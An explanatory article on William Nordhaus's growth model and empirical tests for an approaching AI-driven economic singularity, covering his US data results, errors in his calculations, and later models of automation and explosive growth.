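# William Nordhaus's tests for an approaching economic singularity

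## The 2015 growth model: how cheaper computing could make growth accelerate

An economic singularity is a hypothetical point after which progress in computing and artificial intelligence makes economic growth accelerate without limit. In a September 2015 working paper, the Yale economist William Nordhaus asked whether the United States was approaching one. He dated its start to when growth passes 20% a year. An economy growing at that rate doubles in less than four years, compared with 35 years at 2%, which is roughly how fast output per person has grown in rich countries since the Industrial Revolution.

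The idea of a singularity came from computer science. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Later writers, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, extrapolated the falling cost of computing to predict when machines would match the human brain. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2015) estimated that the cost of a standard computation had fallen by 53% a year since 1940, but he questioned whether this trend would lead to a singularity. The economy "does not run on bits alone", because people need food and firms need labor, energy and materials as well as information. Whether cheaper computing speeds up the whole economy therefore depends on how easily information can replace other goods and inputs.

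The 53% annual decline is probably a slip, but it doesn't affect the argument. In *The Progress of Computing*, Nordhaus (2001) estimated that computer power grew 55% a year between 1940 and 2001. If a dollar buys 53% more computing each year, the cost of a given computation falls by about 35%, which is within the range of 25 to 45 percent that Nordhaus (2007) reports from recent studies of computer prices in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*. His 2015 chart also suggests a slip, because 72 years of 53% declines would have cut the cost by a factor of more than 10^23, while the chart's whole scale spans only sixteen powers of ten.

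### The terms

A bakery can stand in for the economy. It makes bread with labor (the bakers) and capital (the ovens, the till and the order-tracking software). The till and the software are information capital, Nordhaus's name for computers, communication equipment, software and similar assets. If $70 of every $100 the bakery earns goes to staff, the remaining $30 goes to capital, so the capital share is 30%. The capital-output ratio is the stock of capital, adjusted for quality, divided by the amount of bread produced.

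If a bakery replaces its oven with one that bakes twice as many loaves, it in effect owns two of the old ovens. Economists call this capital-augmenting progress. If the bakery sells more bread with the same staff and equipment because someone has found a better way to organize the morning's work, economists attribute the gain to total factor productivity, the part of output growth that growth in labor and capital does not explain.

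The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily buyers replace one input or good with another when their relative price changes. Trammell and Korinek (2020) explain in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that when the relative price of one input falls by 1%, buyers raise its relative quantity by σ%. For left and right shoes, σ is zero, since nobody buys extra left shoes when their price falls.

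The threshold is 1 because spending is price times quantity. If ovens get 1% cheaper and the bakery raises its ratio of ovens to bakers by more than 1%, ovens' share of its costs rises. If it raises the ratio by less than 1%, their share falls, even though the bakery has more of them. Trammell and Korinek's examples are food, whose share of household budgets fell as it became plentiful, and factory goods, which replaced handmade ones so easily that people spent a larger share of their incomes on them as they became cheap.

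### From cheap computing to accelerating growth

Nordhaus took the standard growth model of economics and changed one thing in it. Labor L and information capital K produce a single good Y, which people can either consume or turn into more capital:

Y = F(AK, L)

L absorbs every input other than information capital and grows slowly, at a rate n. A is the efficiency of capital. All technical progress in the model is growth in A, at a constant rate h. People save and invest a fixed fraction s of output, so that, leaving wear and tear aside, the capital stock grows at the rate sY/K. Output then grows at a weighted average of the growth rates of effective capital and labor:

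growth of Y = α(h + sY/K) + (1 − α)n

The weight α is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1%. In competitive markets, it equals capital's share of income. Effective capital, AK, grows faster than labor, so the economy's path depends on how α changes as capital accumulates. The value of σ determines that change.

If σ is below 1, the capital share shrinks toward zero and growth falls to n. Output per person stops growing, however fast computers improve, because the bakery has plenty of ovens but too few bakers. The economists Jones and Tonetti call the same kind of bottleneck among tasks "weak links". In real economies, output per person has kept growing because technical progress has also made labor more productive, an effect the model leaves out.

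If σ is exactly 1 (the Cobb-Douglas case), the capital share stays constant and growth settles at n + αh/(1 − α). With a capital share of 30%, progress of 10% a year and constant labor, growth settles at 4.3% a year and stays there indefinitely.

If σ is above 1, the capital share climbs toward 100%. Labor matters less and less to output, and production approaches Y = cAK, where c is a constant. Output per unit of capital now rises at the rate h, and with it the pace at which savings add to the capital stock. Counting time t from the point where labor has become negligible, and setting A to 1 at that point, the growth equation becomes

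growth of Y = h + sc·e^(ht)

so that the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Suppose that sc is 5% and h is 10%. Growth is 15% a year at the start, 24% after ten years, 47% after twenty and 110% after thirty.

Trammell and Korinek distinguish two effects. When the elasticity is above 1, capital no longer depends on labor, so machines can build more machines even if workers are scarce. That alone gives steady growth at the rate scA. Growth accelerates because progress in A keeps shortening the time a stock of machines needs to reproduce itself.

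Output stays finite at every date, even though its growth rate rises without limit. Adding up the growth rates from the start to any date t gives ht + (sc/h)(e^(ht) − 1), which is finite, and output is its starting level times e raised to that number. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, call such a path a "Type I" growth explosion and derive essentially the same equation for an economy in which machines do every task in making goods. In a "Type II" explosion, output becomes infinite at a definite date. This happens, for example, when output's growth rate is proportional to its level. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes half a year and the third a quarter, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years.

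A Type II path requires advances in technology to speed up further advances, as they can in models where AI automates research. In Nordhaus's model, h is a constant that nothing in the economy can raise. Kendiukhov (2020) objects in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* that Nordhaus does not distinguish the two kinds of singularity. That is a fair criticism of Nordhaus's text, but his equations allow only the first kind.

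Physical limits would eventually interrupt either path. The later edition of the survey, Trammell and Korinek's *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), adds a fixed factor, which they call land, that always earns 5% of income. Growth then settles at a constant rate instead of accelerating forever, but that rate is more than ten times as high as before automation.

### The simulation

Nordhaus found the result surprising, so he ran a numerical simulation to check that it was not a mistake and would not take millennia to appear. He held labor constant, set capital-augmenting progress at 10% a year and set σ at 1.25. Growth rises slowly for decades and then, after about 70 years, "goes off the charts". It passes 20% a year when the capital share passes about 80%. The capital stock must then be growing by 15% a year, because the growth equation gives 0.8 × (10% + 15%) = 20%.

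Wages also soar, making workers very rich. By year 80 they are growing by 200% a year. Labor's share of income still heads toward zero, because wages in this model grow at 1/σ times the rate of output, or four-fifths as fast when σ is 1.25. Nordhaus called this the "euthanasia of the laboring classes", adapting John Maynard Keynes's phrase about people who live on interest.

The wage result holds only if labor remains at least slightly different from capital. Trammell and Korinek point out that if machines are perfect substitutes for workers, accumulating more machines does not raise wages. Nordhaus considered a version with two kinds of worker in which information capital substitutes perfectly for the unskilled. Unskilled wages then fall in step with the price of capital, while skilled wages rise rapidly. His historical parallel is the "lightning calculators" of the nineteenth century, people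 who could add several columns of figures at once and were paid a premium until adding machines arrived.

In Nordhaus's model, interest rates should rise as growth accelerates, as they do in Trammell and Korinek. When Y = cAK, one more unit of capital yields cA a year, and cA rises at the rate h. This rise contradicts his commentary, in which he wrote that the return on capital and real interest rates would fall to zero.

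Nordhaus's conclusion about shares differs from that of Herbert Simon, the economist and pioneer of computer science whose *The Shape of Automation* (1965) was among the first attempts to answer this question. Simon believed that computers would eventually be able to do anything a person can do, but he expected no great acceleration in productivity. He reasoned that when an innovation lowers the labor or capital that a product requires, competition pushes up wages or the return on capital until cost equals price again. Since savers supply more capital whenever its return rises, the return stays roughly where it was, and nearly all of the gain goes to labor. Simon also treated the capital share as nearly constant. Nordhaus considered that a mistake, and in his own model the share stays constant only when σ equals 1.

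### How much capital it takes

How far σ must exceed 1 makes an enormous difference to the timing. When σ does not change over time (economists call this a constant-elasticity production function), the capital share obeys a simple rule:

capital share / (1 − capital share) = constant × (AK/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

Nordhaus's simulated economy crosses into the singularity when the capital share reaches 80%. If the share rises from 30% to 80%, the left side goes from 30/70, or 0.43, to 80/20, or 4, a 9.33-fold increase. With σ at 1.25, the exponent on the right is 0.2, so effective capital per worker, AK/L, has to rise by 9.33 to the fifth power, about 70,800-fold. With σ at 2, the exponent is 0.5, so AK/L has to rise by only 9.33 squared, about 87-fold.

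| σ | Rise in effective capital per worker | Years at 10% a year | Years at 15% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 47 billion-fold | 258 | 176 |
| 1.25 | 70,800-fold | 117 | 80 |
| 1.5 | 813-fold | 70 | 48 |
| 2 | 87-fold | 47 | 32 |

The 10% column includes only improvements in machines. In the full model, the number of machines per worker also grows at an increasing rate, so Nordhaus's simulation took off after 70 years rather than 117. In his equations, if capital initially grows by 4.3% a year, its share rises from 30% to 80% in a little over 60 years. The timing depends heavily on σ. The wait is more than three times as long if σ is 1.1 as it is if σ is 1.5, and growth does not take off if σ is below 1. Estimates of σ for the United States fall on both sides of 1, so they do not settle whether a takeoff would happen.

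### The demand side

Consumers can also substitute some goods for others. The economist William Baumol observed in the 1960s that productivity grows much faster in some industries than in others. A haircut takes about as long as it did a century ago, while a television takes far less labor to make than it once did, so haircuts become more expensive relative to televisions. The Baumol effect is the change in overall growth when spending shifts between such industries. Baumol expected "cost disease", in which spending shifts toward industries with slow productivity growth and overall growth falls. Nordhaus pointed out that spending could also shift toward industries with fast productivity growth and raise overall growth, which he called "cost euphoria".

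His example has two goods, information and handicrafts, and the outcome again depends on σ. Each year, the ratio of spending on information to spending on handicrafts changes by (σ − 1) times the difference between productivity growth in information and in handicrafts. If σ is 1.25 and productivity grows 10 percentage points faster in information, the ratio rises by 2.5% a year. Computers made up about 2.0% of consumption in 2000. At that pace they would reach 2.6% after a decade, which is almost exactly the share they did reach. This adds only about 0.06 percentage points to overall growth after ten years, because the share starts so small.

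Nordhaus tested whether spending generally shifts toward categories with rising or falling relative prices, using US government data on up to 90 categories of consumption from 1929 to 2012. He regressed each category's change in spending on its change in relative price. A positive coefficient means that categories with rising prices take a growing share of budgets, which is Baumol's disease. The coefficient was 0.44 over the whole period and 0.19 with the sub-periods pooled; both are statistically significant, though not by much. The evidence for the disease is strongest from 1948 to 1969, when the coefficient was 0.90. After 1990, when computers and the internet spread, it was −0.17, which suggests euphoria but is too imprecise to be strong evidence. The method assumes that prices fall because technology improves and not because tastes change.

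Six information-technology categories took a growing share of spending as a group while their prices fell, but internet access accounted for much of the rise. Video equipment's share of spending fell even though it got 11% cheaper a year.

Nordhaus estimated the resulting drag on consumption growth at about 0.1% a year, using twelve industries with reliable price data. Most of the drag comes from gasoline, on which drivers spend more when the price rises. Without gasoline, it is 0.015% a year. The safer reading is that shifts in consumer spending have barely affected American growth in either direction.

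In 2015 Nordhaus treated demand as a second possible route to a singularity. The revised version, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), withdraws that claim. Even if consumers spent everything on information, consumption would grow only as fast as productivity in the information sector, 10% a year in his example, and growth would stay at that rate. In the two-good model, inputs grow at a rate set outside the model, and nothing consumers buy is used to produce more of them. On the supply side, by contrast, the economy produces information capital and uses it to produce more.

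## The tests and their results, 2015 to 2021

In Nordhaus's simulation, growth stays unremarkable for decades before it accelerates, so GDP alone would give little warning. Other quantities in the model should change along the way, and most of them have a counterpart in US statistics. In 2015 Nordhaus chose six of these as tests for a supply-side singularity. The seventh test was the demand-side test of consumer spending. Five of the seven tests were negative and two were positive.

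The numbers in the table come from the January 2017 revision, in which Nordhaus kept the price and wage data in an appendix after dropping those two tests.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | US data | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth rises | Total factor productivity growth peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| Capital share rises | Up about 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000 | Positive |
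| Capital prices fall ever faster relative to wages | No lasting acceleration between 1960 and 2012 | Negative |
| Capital-output ratio rises ever faster | Fell 0.5% a year in 1960–1990, 1.2% in 1990–2000 and 0.2% in 2000–2012 | Negative |
| Information capital's share of all capital rises | 4.6% in 1960, 9.1% in 1990, 10.1% in 2012 | Positive |
| Wage growth rises | 1.8% a year in 1960–1990, 2.0% in 1990–2000, 1.1% in 2000–2013 | Negative |
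| Consumers spend a growing share on goods that get cheaper | A slight shift the other way, slowing consumption growth by about 0.1% a year | Negative |

### Why the model predicts these signs

If output accelerates while the workforce grows slowly, output per worker must accelerate too. Total factor productivity should also speed up, because in the model it grows at the rate αh, the capital share times the rate of progress in capital. With progress of 10% a year, productivity growth would rise from 3% a year when the capital share is 30% to 8% when the share is 80%. This assumes that statisticians do not already count a better machine as more capital. If they did so perfectly, all of the improvement would appear as growth in capital rather than productivity.

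Nordhaus estimated total factor productivity back to 1890, using Bureau of Labor Statistics figures from 1948 onward. Productivity growth by decade follows an upside-down U, with slow growth since 1970. He called rising productivity growth the most important implication of the model, but a poor way to identify a singularity, since productivity growth can speed up for other reasons.

The capital share should rise if σ is above 1. Nordhaus measured it from 1948 to 2015 as all income other than employee compensation. In the economy as a whole, it had almost no trend before 2000 and then began to rise. But besides the return on machines, this measure includes depreciation, mineral royalties, the earnings of the self-employed and income from owner-occupied housing. Some economists attribute much of the increase to housing or to measurement error, so Nordhaus treated his figure as probably an upper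 bound. He also left open whether cheaper computing contributed to the rise.

Two of the tests use wages. In the model, wages accelerate while each unit of effective capital gets cheaper at the steady rate h, so the price of capital should fall relative to wages at an increasing rate. Actual wage growth, adjusted for the prices of what the economy produces, fell from 2.0% a year in the 1990s to 1.1% after 2000. That slowdown alone reduced the annual rate at which capital was getting cheaper relative to labor by almost a percentage point.

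Better and cheaper machines should also make capital more plentiful relative to output. Yet the quality-adjusted stock of private capital grew more slowly than business output in all three periods. Stocks of information capital grew faster than output, but the gap narrowed from 21.1% a year in the 1990s to 6.3% in 2000–2012 for computers, and from 10.2% to 3.2% for software. Nordhaus was looking for an accelerating rise in the overall ratio of capital to output, but his own equations imply that the ratio levels off once output is proportional to effective capital (Y = cAK), because the two then grow at the same rate. The measured ratio fell, so it fails the test by either standard.

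Information capital should make up nearly all of the capital stock close to a singularity. Nordhaus counted information-processing equipment and intellectual property products, which include software, research and development, and entertainment. Their combined share more than doubled between 1960 and 2012, so he scored the test as positive.

Most of that increase came before 1990, however. From 1990 to 2012 the share of information-processing equipment fell from 4.5% to 3.7%, while software rose from 0.7% to 1.6%. Together they rose only from 5.2% to 5.3%. Nearly all of the later increase came from research and development and other intellectual property, some of which, such as drug research and films, is not computing. With a narrower definition of information capital, this test would have been close to neutral for the last two decades of the data.

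### How the two positive tests gave "100 years or more"

Nordhaus extrapolated the two positive results to estimate how far away a singularity might be. Since 2000, the capital share had risen by 0.47 percentage points a year. He extended that trend in a straight line to 80%, the level at which his simulated economy enters the singularity. The share would reach 80% in about 2100, give or take 20 years. In his summary table, he gave the wait as 100 years.

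The date of 2100 is right if the capital share was about 40% in 2015. At 0.47 percentage points a year, the share would take about 85 years to rise from 40% to 80%.

The model predicts that capital's share will follow a curve, though, because under the share formula, steady growth in effective capital per worker raises the ratio of capital's share to labor's share by a constant percentage each year. At a capital share of 40%, the ratio is 40/60, or 0.67, and adding 0.47 percentage points to the share raises the ratio by about 2%. At a capital share of 80%, the ratio is 4, six times as high, and growth of 2% a year would take about 90 years to get there. The curve is steeper than the straight line while the share is near 50% and flatter as it approaches 80%, so the two methods give almost the same date.

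In the full model, effective capital grows faster over time, which shortens the wait to about 75 years if σ is 1.25, labor is constant, and capital initially grows at the same rate as output.

The choice of years matters much more. Nordhaus also estimated the trend since 1990, at only 0.19 points a year. At that pace the same 40 points would take about 210 years, so his margin of 20 years is far too narrow.

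For information's share of capital, Nordhaus extended the growth rate of 1960–2012 and again used 80% as the threshold, although in the simulation that figure refers to capital's share of income. He concluded that reaching the threshold would take more than a century. The shares in the table grew by 1.5% a year, which would bring them to 80% in about 2150. At the pace since 1990, it would take more than 400 years.

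Both projections assume that present trends continue. They are a fair response to the claim that a singularity is already visible in these two series, but they cannot show when one would occur, because a singularity is defined by acceleration.

### The elasticity of substitution

In the 2017 revision, Nordhaus left the demand side out of the count and replaced the price and wage tests with two new ones. The first is whether σ is above 1, and the second is whether productivity is growing rapidly in ways that official statistics might not capture. Of the six tests, three were now negative, one was ambiguous and two were "weakly positive".

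The result for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor (σ), on which the whole model depends, is ambiguous. Nordhaus estimated σ for US nonfarm business from 1948 to 2014 by solving for it in the formula for capital's share of income. If that share rises as capital per worker rises, σ appears to be above 1. But the share may also rise because new technology favors capital over labor, whatever the value of σ. A regression can allow for this by including a time trend.

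Nordhaus's estimate of σ is 1.08 without a trend, significantly above 1, and 0.66 with one, significantly below 1. When he corrected for the tendency of one year's deviation to carry over into the next, the estimates were 1.12 and 0.75, neither significantly different from 1. The estimates are higher for the years after 1965 (1.19 without a trend and 0.83 with one) than for the years before (0.93 and 0.48).

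One reason to prefer the lower figures is that leaving out the trend assumes technical progress helps capital and labor equally, whereas in the singularity model all progress goes to capital. A test of that model should therefore allow for a trend, and σ is then below 1 in every period. This argument is not conclusive, because official capital figures already count some of the improvement in machines as additional capital, which leaves less for the trend to capture.

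Even with σ at 1.08, the capital share would take more than 250 years to rise from 40% to 80% if effective capital per worker grew 10% a year.

The earlier studies Nordhaus reviewed also fall on both sides of 1, and he wrote that on this parameter "the data speak softly if at all". Kenneth Arrow and colleagues, who introduced the constant-elasticity function in 1961, generally found values below 1, while Ernst Berndt's 1976 estimates clustered around 1.2. In a 2008 survey, Robert Chirinko judged that the evidence favored a value below 1. In 2014, Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman estimated about 1.25, while Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval estimated 0.7 for US manufacturing.

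He also calculated elasticities for information capital alone, by comparing changes in its price with changes in its share of the capital stock. For information-processing equipment the elasticity was 1.57 over the whole period from 1929 to 2015, but it has fallen a long way:

| | 1965–1989 | 1989–2000 | 2000–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information-processing equipment | 1.70 | 1.03 | 0.71 |
| Computers | 1.33 | 1.05 | 0.60 |
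| Communication equipment | 2.05 | 1.08 | 0.60 |
| Software | 2.65 | 3.64 | 1.25 |

At an elasticity of substitution of 0.71, a 10% fall in the relative price of information equipment reduces its share of the capital stock by about 3%. Hardware therefore matters less and less to the economy as it gets cheaper, which is the opposite of what a singularity requires. Software still passes the test, but by a smaller margin than before. These figures are not independent of the information-capital test, because both use the same capital shares. They also describe how well computers replace other equipment and buildings, while the model depends on how well computers replace workers.

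### Could the statistics be hiding a takeoff?

Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, argued in 2015 that Silicon Valley's products were raising productivity in ways that nobody could measure well. For example, as of 2016 the Bureau of Labor Statistics made no explicit adjustment for the improving quality of phones. Nordhaus estimated that phone cameras alone gave people benefits worth about $25 billion a year by making photographs cheap.

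His reply begins with the fact that businesses bought 77% of information technology in 2002. If statisticians miss some of the improvement in an airline's software and computers, the airline seems to use fewer inputs than it really does, and its measured productivity grows faster. The gain is still counted, but in the wrong industry. Nordhaus passed over a partial exception, which is equipment. It counts as investment and therefore as part of GDP, so missing its improvement lowers measured output as well as measured inputs.

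By this reasoning, if official figures greatly understate progress in information technology, productivity growth should be rapid, and perhaps accelerating, in the industries that use it. Nordhaus tested this with Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates for 1987 to 2014. Productivity grew fastest in computer and electronic products, at 7.6% a year, followed by air transportation at 2.7%. Of the 34 industries and sectors he listed, productivity growth sped up after 2000 in 14 and slowed in 20. The biggest improvement was in data processing and internet publishing, which is itself part of information technology. He scored the test as negative.

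That leaves what consumers buy, where missed improvements can't show up in another industry's figures. These purchases came to about 2.5% of GDP. Nordhaus supposed that official figures understate their productivity growth by 10% a year, which he considered "surely an upper bound", and concluded that this would lower measured aggregate productivity growth by 0.025% a year. That is an arithmetic slip, which he printed in both 2015 and 2017. Ten percent of 2.5% is 0.25%.

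Another calculation in the same appendix confirms the mistake. The economist Jerry Hausman had estimated that official figures for telecommunications were off by about 2 percentage points a year because they included cell phones too late. Nordhaus applied this estimate to a category that makes up 2.3% of consumer spending and correctly got an effect of about 0.05% a year. The mistaken calculation assumes an error five times as large on a similar share of the economy, so its effect should be about five times as large, but Nordhaus's figure is only half as large.

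The correction weakens his claim that mismeasured consumer technology "hardly makes a dent" in the productivity slowdown, because 0.25% a year is a quarter of the total factor productivity growth recorded for 2000–2014. His conclusion about the singularity still holds. Even at his upper bound, productivity would have grown by about 1.25% a year instead of 1.0%. Correcting a constant error adds the same amount to growth every year, so mismeasurement could hide an acceleration only if the error kept getting larger.

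### The 2021 article

Nordhaus published the final version in *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics* in 2021, with slightly more cautious wording. In 2017 he had ended by stating flatly that the economic singularity is not near. In the introduction to the 2021 article, reprinted in the blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024), he calls this a "tentative conclusion" and presents the tests as a source of "early warning signs".

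The 2021 article appears to use the same tests as in 2017. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* lists six indicators from the article. Five are substitution between capital and labor, productivity growth, the capital share, the capital-output ratio and information capital's share. The sixth also concerns productivity and is presumably the search for hidden gains outside the information-technology industries. The list omits the price and wage tests of 2015.

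Much of the evidence was several years old by the time the article came out. The article gives the fall in computing costs only up to 2014. Nordhaus (2021) deposited the underlying files as *Data and Code for: Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, and their dates limit how recent the data can be. He last changed the file on capital stocks in June 2014, so the tests of the capital-output ratio and of information capital cannot include anything later; in the 2017 revision, both stop at 2012. The file on productivity by industry has October 2016 in its name, but he last saved it in August 2019. The file on total factor productivity dates from September 2019 and may contain more recent figures.

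## Objections to the tests and rival models of growth, 2015 to 2026

The economist Robin Hanson, who had built his own growth model of machine intelligence in 2001, welcomed Nordhaus's paper when it was new. In *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, he wrote that the paper "sets a good standard for future efforts". He noted that the data contradict four of the six supply-side predictions, and that the best estimates of σ are below 1. Hanson thought this one model had failed, not the whole idea, and asked whether anyone could find a simple model of a singularity that fits the data better.

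Users of the Effective Altruism Forum discussed the journal article in 2021, under the title *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?* One commenter agreed that slow productivity growth and the century-long extrapolations are both evidence against a singularity soon. Based only on economic evidence of this kind, the commenter would put the chance of a singularity by 2100 below 50%, but would still give an early one a meaningful chance.

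Others asked how the tests compare with David Roodman's projection of future growth from the long-run trend in world output. Max Daniel replied that neither model is clearly more detailed, since Roodman's allows for random shocks while Nordhaus's assumes more about how labor and capital combine. The first commenter thought Roodman's projection was too early by at least 20 to 40 years, because slow periods tend to persist and growth has been sluggish for about 40 years. The commenter did not trust Nordhaus's method more, though, because it relies on a small amount of fairly short-term data.

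### A threshold that past data cannot reveal

One reader of Nordhaus objected on the forum LessWrong that historical statistics could not contain even a hint of a singularity that starts only once AI can improve itself. I. J. Good had a similar worry in 1959. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper, reports that he thought a mechanical brain would probably not be very useful until it was close to a critical size, so the transition would be very short.

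Trammell and Korinek make the objection precise with a model in which firms already know how to build a robot that can do any job, but the robot costs more than a worker. Technical progress keeps raising wages while the robot's cost stays the same, so robots eventually become worth building. Until then, growth is steady, the capital share is constant and σ is exactly 1. Afterwards, an additional robot is a perfect substitute for an additional worker, growth accelerates and labor's share falls toward zero. An economist who ran Nordhaus's tests a year before the switch would find nothing unusual.

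The best reply is that firms still have to build the machines, and the statistics would change while they did. Suppose the capital share is 40%, σ is now 2, and effective capital per worker starts to grow by 30% a year. For the share to reach 80%, the ratio of capital's share to labor's has to rise sixfold, from 0.67 to 4. With σ at 2, this requires effective capital per worker to rise 36-fold (six squared), which takes about 12 years if growth compounds continuously and just under 14 if it compounds once a year.

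The change would be easy to detect, because the capital share would rise by more than 3.5 percentage points in the first year, compared with the 0.47 points a year that Nordhaus found after 2000. GDP growth would show the change even sooner. With constant labor, output grows at the capital share times 30%, which is 12% a year at the start. Growth passes 20%, the rate Nordhaus uses to define a singularity, after about seven years, when the capital share is 67%. His 80% mark for the capital share comes from a slower simulation and is too high for this case.

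Nordhaus wrote that the decline of labor's share "will flash sufficient warning signals" for people to work out how such a society should be organized. That is true in his simulation, where the buildup lasts for decades. In the faster example, economists might need two years of data to distinguish a takeoff from an ordinary boom, which would leave about five years before growth passed 20%.

Productivity statistics could also show gains late. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson describe a "productivity J-curve", which *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) includes in its overview of the field. Firms that adopt a major new technology first invest heavily in reorganizing their work. Statisticians miss much of that investment, so the measured gains come only later.

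### Information capital and all other capital

Nordhaus's model and his measurements use different definitions of capital. In the model, he counts only information capital as capital and "sweep[s] all other capital into labor". His test of the capital share, however, counts all income that does not go to employees as capital income. Higher rents on houses therefore count as movement toward the singularity, although the model groups housing with labor.

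Information capital's share of income is much smaller than 40%. It made up 10.1% of the capital stock in 2012, so if every dollar of capital earned the same, it would receive about 4% of national income. It probably receives more, because computers and software wear out quickly and have to earn back their cost in a few years. If a dollar of information capital earns 35 cents a year and a dollar of other capital earns 8 cents, information capital receives about 13% of national income.

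The climb to 80% takes longer from these lower shares. With σ at 2 and growth of 30% a year, it takes about 22 years from 13% and 30 years from 4%, instead of 12 years from 40%. The longer climb supports Nordhaus's conclusion, but the objection also weakens one of his two positive results, since the rise in the capital share may have little to do with computers. The σ in this calculation measures how easily information capital replaces labor and all other capital together, so it differs from both of the elasticities that he estimated.

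The broad measure, the share of national income earned by all capital, is still useful because it sets an upper limit on the share earned by information capital. If all capital earns about 40%, information capital cannot earn 80%, so the singularity in Nordhaus's model has not arrived.

His use of the 80% mark for information capital's share of the capital stock is harder to defend. All capital in the model is information capital from the start, so the model implies no such threshold. With the earnings assumed above, information capital that made up 80% of the stock would receive about 95% of all capital income. If labor still earned 60% of national income, information capital's share would be only 38%, so an economy could pass this test and still be far from a singularity.

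Even GDP may be a poor guide. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, argues that technology could advance far faster than it does now while measured real GDP growth hardly changed. This could happen because statisticians weight each product's growth by its share of spending, so a product that becomes almost free counts for almost nothing. Such an economy might never grow 20% a year, however fast its technology improved.

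### AI that speeds up research

In Nordhaus's model, machines improve at a constant rate, whatever happens in the rest of the economy. He knew of models in which research results speed up further research, but he set them aside because productivity growth had not accelerated and the models left out diminishing returns to research.

Newer models include diminishing returns. The standard version, which Trammell and Korinek use, is

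growth of A = constant × R^λ / A^β

where A is the level of technology and R is the amount of research effort. A positive β means that ideas get harder to find as technology advances. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of progress, for example because some of them duplicate each other's work.

As long as people do the research, R can grow in the long run only as fast as the population. If machines do it, R grows with the stock of machines, which grows with output, which grows with A. The growth rate of technology is then proportional to A^(λ − β), so it rises if λ is greater than β and falls if λ is smaller.

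For the US economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues estimate that λ/β is about one-third. At that value, automating research alone gives a temporary burst of progress but no lasting acceleration. The ratio looks much higher in the industries closest to AI, at about 5 for semiconductors and above 1 for software. These two estimates may be too high, because they rest on the assumption that the industries learned nothing from research done elsewhere.

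Automating production as well makes acceleration much easier. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, write output as Y = AK^b, where b is the percentage by which output rises when the number of machines rises by 1%. Growth accelerates if λ/β + b exceeds 1. With λ/β at 0.32, this happens when b is above 0.68, and b should be close to 1 if machines can do all the work.

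They also show that growth could exceed 30% a year without any technical progress. This would require AI systems that cost about $15,000 for each worker they replace, and an economy that saves at least 20% of its income. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They say regulation and scarce inputs such as land and energy, among other things, could prevent it.

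Partly automating research could instead reduce growth. An inventor profits from a new product only until someone makes a better one. In an appendix, Aghion, Jones and Jones present a model in which partial automation shortens that period so much that growth falls.

### When some tasks still need people

The bottleneck argument also begins with Aghion, Jones and Jones. In their model, producing anything requires many tasks, and doing more of one does little to make up for doing less of another. Machines can do some of the tasks, and people have to do the rest.

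When automation halves the number of tasks left to people, twice as many workers are available for each remaining task, which has the same effect as making workers more productive. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 and machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, the effective amount of labor grows by 2% a year. That is close to the historical growth rate of output per person in rich countries.

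Both sides of the debate can use this result. It explains how automation could continue for a very long time without speeding up growth, because the remaining human tasks limit overall output. But it also means growth could look normal even when machines already do 99% of tasks. In Trammell and Korinek's version, growth takes off only when machines can do everything, or when automation gets so far ahead of the supply of machines that people continue to do tasks machines could do.

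Nordhaus's indicators would therefore behave very differently depending on what AI automates:

| Indicator | Research only | A steadily growing share of production tasks | All research and production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | Rises, perhaps temporarily | Steady | Rises |
| Capital share | Little change | Little change | Rises toward 100% |
| Capital-output ratio | Little change | Little change | Rises, then levels off |
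| σ between capital and labor | At or below 1 | Below 1 | Above 1 |

Only full automation would turn all four indicators positive. If AI automated research first, productivity would be the indicator to watch, although Nordhaus considered it a poor way to identify a singularity.

The capital share could also rise without a singularity following. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), AI's share of income rises at first and then falls back toward zero if people remain essential for some of the work, because human labor becomes the scarce input. Nordhaus had only ten or fifteen years of a rising share, which would fit this path as well as the start of a takeoff.

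Research has bottlenecks of its own. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) asks when better AI software would keep speeding up the development of AI software. In its model, this happens if

λ × (the smaller of η and μ/(1 − σ)) > β

Here η is how fast effective computing power grows as the technology improves, μ is how fast the share of research tasks that require people falls, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. Suppose η and λ are 1, β is 0.8 and σ is 0.5. If μ is 0.3, the left side is 0.6 and there is no explosion, even if computing power grows much faster. Raising μ to 0.5 brings the left side to 1, and growth then explodes.

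The model closest to what Hanson asked for appeared in June 2026. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) assume that AI learns each task from data and that the economy creates those data whenever it performs the task. More output means more data, which make machines more productive and let them take over more tasks. The machines then produce more output and capital. Growth depends on the level of output, so output becomes infinite at a finite date.

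Farboodi and colleagues compare this result with Nordhaus's "supply-side singularity" and point out two differences. Nordhaus assumes steady technical progress from outside the economy, whereas their economy generates its own. He also needs σ above 1, but in their model capital and labor can be poor substitutes at any given moment because the set of automated tasks keeps expanding. Their model therefore avoids one of the predictions that Hanson considered refuted, though the result is theoretical and not fitted to US statistics. Their model also differs from Nordhaus's in that wages stop growing in the long run instead of soaring.

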